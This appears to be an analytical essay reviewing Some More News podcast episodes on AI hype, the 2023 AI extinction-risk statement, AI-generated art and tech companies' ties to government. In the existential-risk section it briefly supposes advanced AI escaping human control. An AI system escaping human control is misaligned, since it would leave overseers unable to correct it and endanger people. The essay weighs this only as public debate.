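"Hype" can refer to exaggerated claims about what AI can do or about how much money it will make. By late 2026, the claims about what AI can do had held up much better than a skeptic in 2023 might have expected.

In June 2023, chatbots mostly replied to one message at a time. By 2026, AI agents could carry out tasks with many steps, such as writing and testing a computer program. Anyone who took "hype" to mean that AI would soon stop improving was wrong, though companies may still have exaggerated what their software could do in 2023.

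The claims about money are harder to judge, because investors can overpay for a technology that works. Thompson (2026) discussed this possibility in March in *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question*, an episode of a podcast from The Ringer. A year earlier, Thompson had been convinced that AI would become one of the biggest bubbles in the history of capitalism, but the rise of AI agents was starting to change his mind. OpenAI and Anthropic had added billions of dollars in revenue within weeks and were becoming two of the fastest-growing companies ever. However, technology companies were still spending hundreds of billions on chips and data centers, and investors were marking down their shares. Revenue is not profit, so the new sales do not rule out a bubble, but customers were clearly paying for products they could already use.

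### "Some rich people" and the risk of extinction

The "theory among some rich people" is probably existential risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilization. It was in the news at the time. About two weeks before the episode, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a short statement about it. WIRED's *AI Won’t Wipe Out Humanity (Yet)*, a podcast released that week, summarized the statement as a warning that society should take the threat from AI as seriously as nuclear war and pandemics.

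Some rich people did sign the statement, including Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Many researchers also signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared computing's highest prize for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Hinton had just left Google, saying that he wanted to speak freely about the risks. The episode's description is right that rich people held the theory, but it leaves out the people whose opinions carried the most scientific weight. Johnston may have discussed them in the episode, which is nearly an hour long.

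The description also makes the theory sound more certain than the statement did. The signatories called for treating the risk of extinction as a priority, which someone could support even if they thought extinction was unlikely. Far fewer people believed that AI was "going to destroy civilization".

Executives who warn that AI could end the world are also advertising how powerful their products are, and strict rules might suit large companies that can afford to follow them. These are reasons to discount what Altman says, but they apply much less to Bengio, a university professor. Even a self-interested warning can be correct. The dispute is mainly about whether developers can build systems more capable than people and keep them under control, which doesn't depend on how rich the worried people are.

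The claim that AI is overhyped matters more here than it does for jobs. If AI is much weaker than its sellers say, there is less reason to fear that it will escape human control. AI's progress since 2023 makes that argument less reassuring, although it does not show that a catastrophe is likely.

### AI-generated images

The show returned to AI in its first episode of 2025, *Why Does "AI" "Art" Suck So Much?* Bell and Barnes (2025) wrote the hour-long script, which covers why AI-generated images look the way they do, why they appeal to "fascists", and how companies hope to save money with them and so "cheapen the valuable work of creatives". The title puts "AI" and "art" in quotation marks to reject both terms. Michael Swaim, who had starred in After Hours at Cracked, edited the episode.

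The audio version's chapter titles give a better idea of the argument than anything available for the 2023 episode. After a four-minute introduction, Johnston spends about four minutes on why the images look bad, nearly 17 on the creative intent behind art, and nine on the charge that AI art is lazy. Almost half of the episode is about art itself. He then spends 11 minutes on conservatives' fondness for the images, less than five on energy use, and most of the remaining time on corporations.

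The images look the way they do partly because of how the software makes them. Most image generators at the time were diffusion models. Developers train these by adding random noise to huge numbers of captioned pictures, so that the model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise and removes it in small steps, guided by the user's written description. Where the description leaves something open, the model tends to fill it in with whatever was typical of its training pictures. This helps explain why many results look generic. It also helps explain the famous extra fingers, because a model can learn what hands generally look like without learning to count fingers.

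Complaints about how the images look may not last, because developers can fix flaws like extra fingers. The argument about intent is more durable. A painter decides where every mark goes, while someone who types a sentence into an image generator leaves nearly all of those decisions to the software. But photographers also let a machine make the picture, and their choice of subject, moment and frame is usually enough for people to call the result art. The charge of laziness fits a user who accepts the first result much better than one who rejects hundreds and repaints parts of the one they keep.

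The political claim is harder to judge because the episode's description refers to "fascists", while the chapter title, "Conservatives love this stuff", covers far more people. There were examples to use, such as the AI-generated images Trump posted in August 2024 that appeared to show Taylor Swift's fans supporting him. But to show that the right had a special liking for such images, Bell and Barnes would have needed to compare how often people with other politics used them. Conservatives who shared them may also have liked them simply because they were free and quick to make.

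Less than five minutes is not much time to cover AI's energy use, because the energy needed to generate an image, the energy needed to train a model and the total demand from data centers are separate questions. Generating an image can take little energy even if the industry as a whole uses a great deal.

The last part of the episode makes the corporate argument, which also appeared in the 2023 description. This argument does not depend on the images being ugly. If clients care mainly about price, an illustrator can still lose a job to a mediocre picture, and more clients will be willing to switch as the pictures improve. Better software would therefore strengthen the episode's complaint about work, even as it weakened the one about quality. Everyone who made the episode had a personal interest in this, since they earn their living by writing, editing, performing or making graphics. They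 also know the work well, including the parts that a client might not notice were missing.

Neither the description nor the chapter titles mention extinction, possibly just because the episode was about images. The omission doesn't show that Johnston or his writers had changed their minds about the risk. The politics are more prominent than before. The 2023 description mentioned corporations that were eager to use AI and some rich people who thought it would destroy civilization. By 2025, the writers were also connecting the technology with the far right.

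### Technology owners and the government

Two days after the episode on images, the hosts of Even More News discussed a related story with Kaveh Hoda, a doctor who hosts the podcast The House of Pod. That week, Mark Zuckerberg had announced that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, would stop using independent fact-checkers in the United States and rely on corrections written by users. Some More News predicted in its notes for 10 January 2025 that this would "make our information environment even worse". The episode also covered the fires then burning in Los Angeles, during which a false rumor could do harm within hours.

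Whether the prediction was right depends on how quickly users' corrections appear and how many people see them, compared with the fact-checkers' corrections. The notes' description of the decision as eliminating fact-checking on Meta is slightly overstated, because the change at first applied only to the United States. This was an unscripted conversation, unlike the episodes on AI, but the notes do not separate Johnston's opinion from those of the other speakers.

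The scripted show, Some More News, made a much broader argument in *How Right-Wing Tech Billionaires Took Over The World*, a 49-minute episode released on 3 September 2025. According to its description, the big technology companies are now so powerful and so closely tied to the government that it is no surprise that they are "embracing, or at least okay with, fascist authoritarianism".

"Embracing" and "okay with" would need different evidence. Elon Musk had spent heavily to help elect Trump and then led an effort to cut the federal government from inside it, which is active support for the administration. Zuckerberg and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended Trump's inauguration, but a company that depends on government contracts and faces antitrust lawsuits has reasons to stay on good terms with any president. Its owner could be "okay with" a great deal without sharing the president's politics.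 The description also assumes that the term "fascist authoritarianism" fits the Trump administration, a claim that was disputed.

To make the argument, Johnston used Amazon's new version of War of the Worlds, much as he used an old television film about Jayne Mansfield nine months later. The rapper Ice Cube plays a government surveillance analyst who follows an alien invasion on his computer screen, and an Amazon delivery driver and a drone help save the world. Johnston found this suspicious. WIRED's *'War of the Worlds' Isn’t Just Bad. It’s Also Shameless Tech Propaganda* (2025) also criticized the film for making Big Tech the hero of a story about government surveillance, and said it felt like an advertisement for Amazon. Ground News, the show's sponsor, rated all the outlets it found covering that story as left-leaning, so the criticism may have mostly reached people who already distrusted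 Amazon.

The film is good evidence of how flattering a picture of itself Amazon was willing to release. It is much weaker evidence about the company's relations with the Trump administration, because the filmmakers shot it for Universal in 2020 and Amazon only released it in 2025. Contracts, political donations and lobbying records would be better evidence of those relations, though harder to use in a comedy show.

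Johnston also depends on the companies he criticizes. Amazon distributes the podcast through Amazon Music and Audible, and Google owns YouTube. Nothing suggests that either company has interfered with an episode, but an independent show has few ways to reach a large audience without them. This dependence supports the description's point about their power better than the film does.
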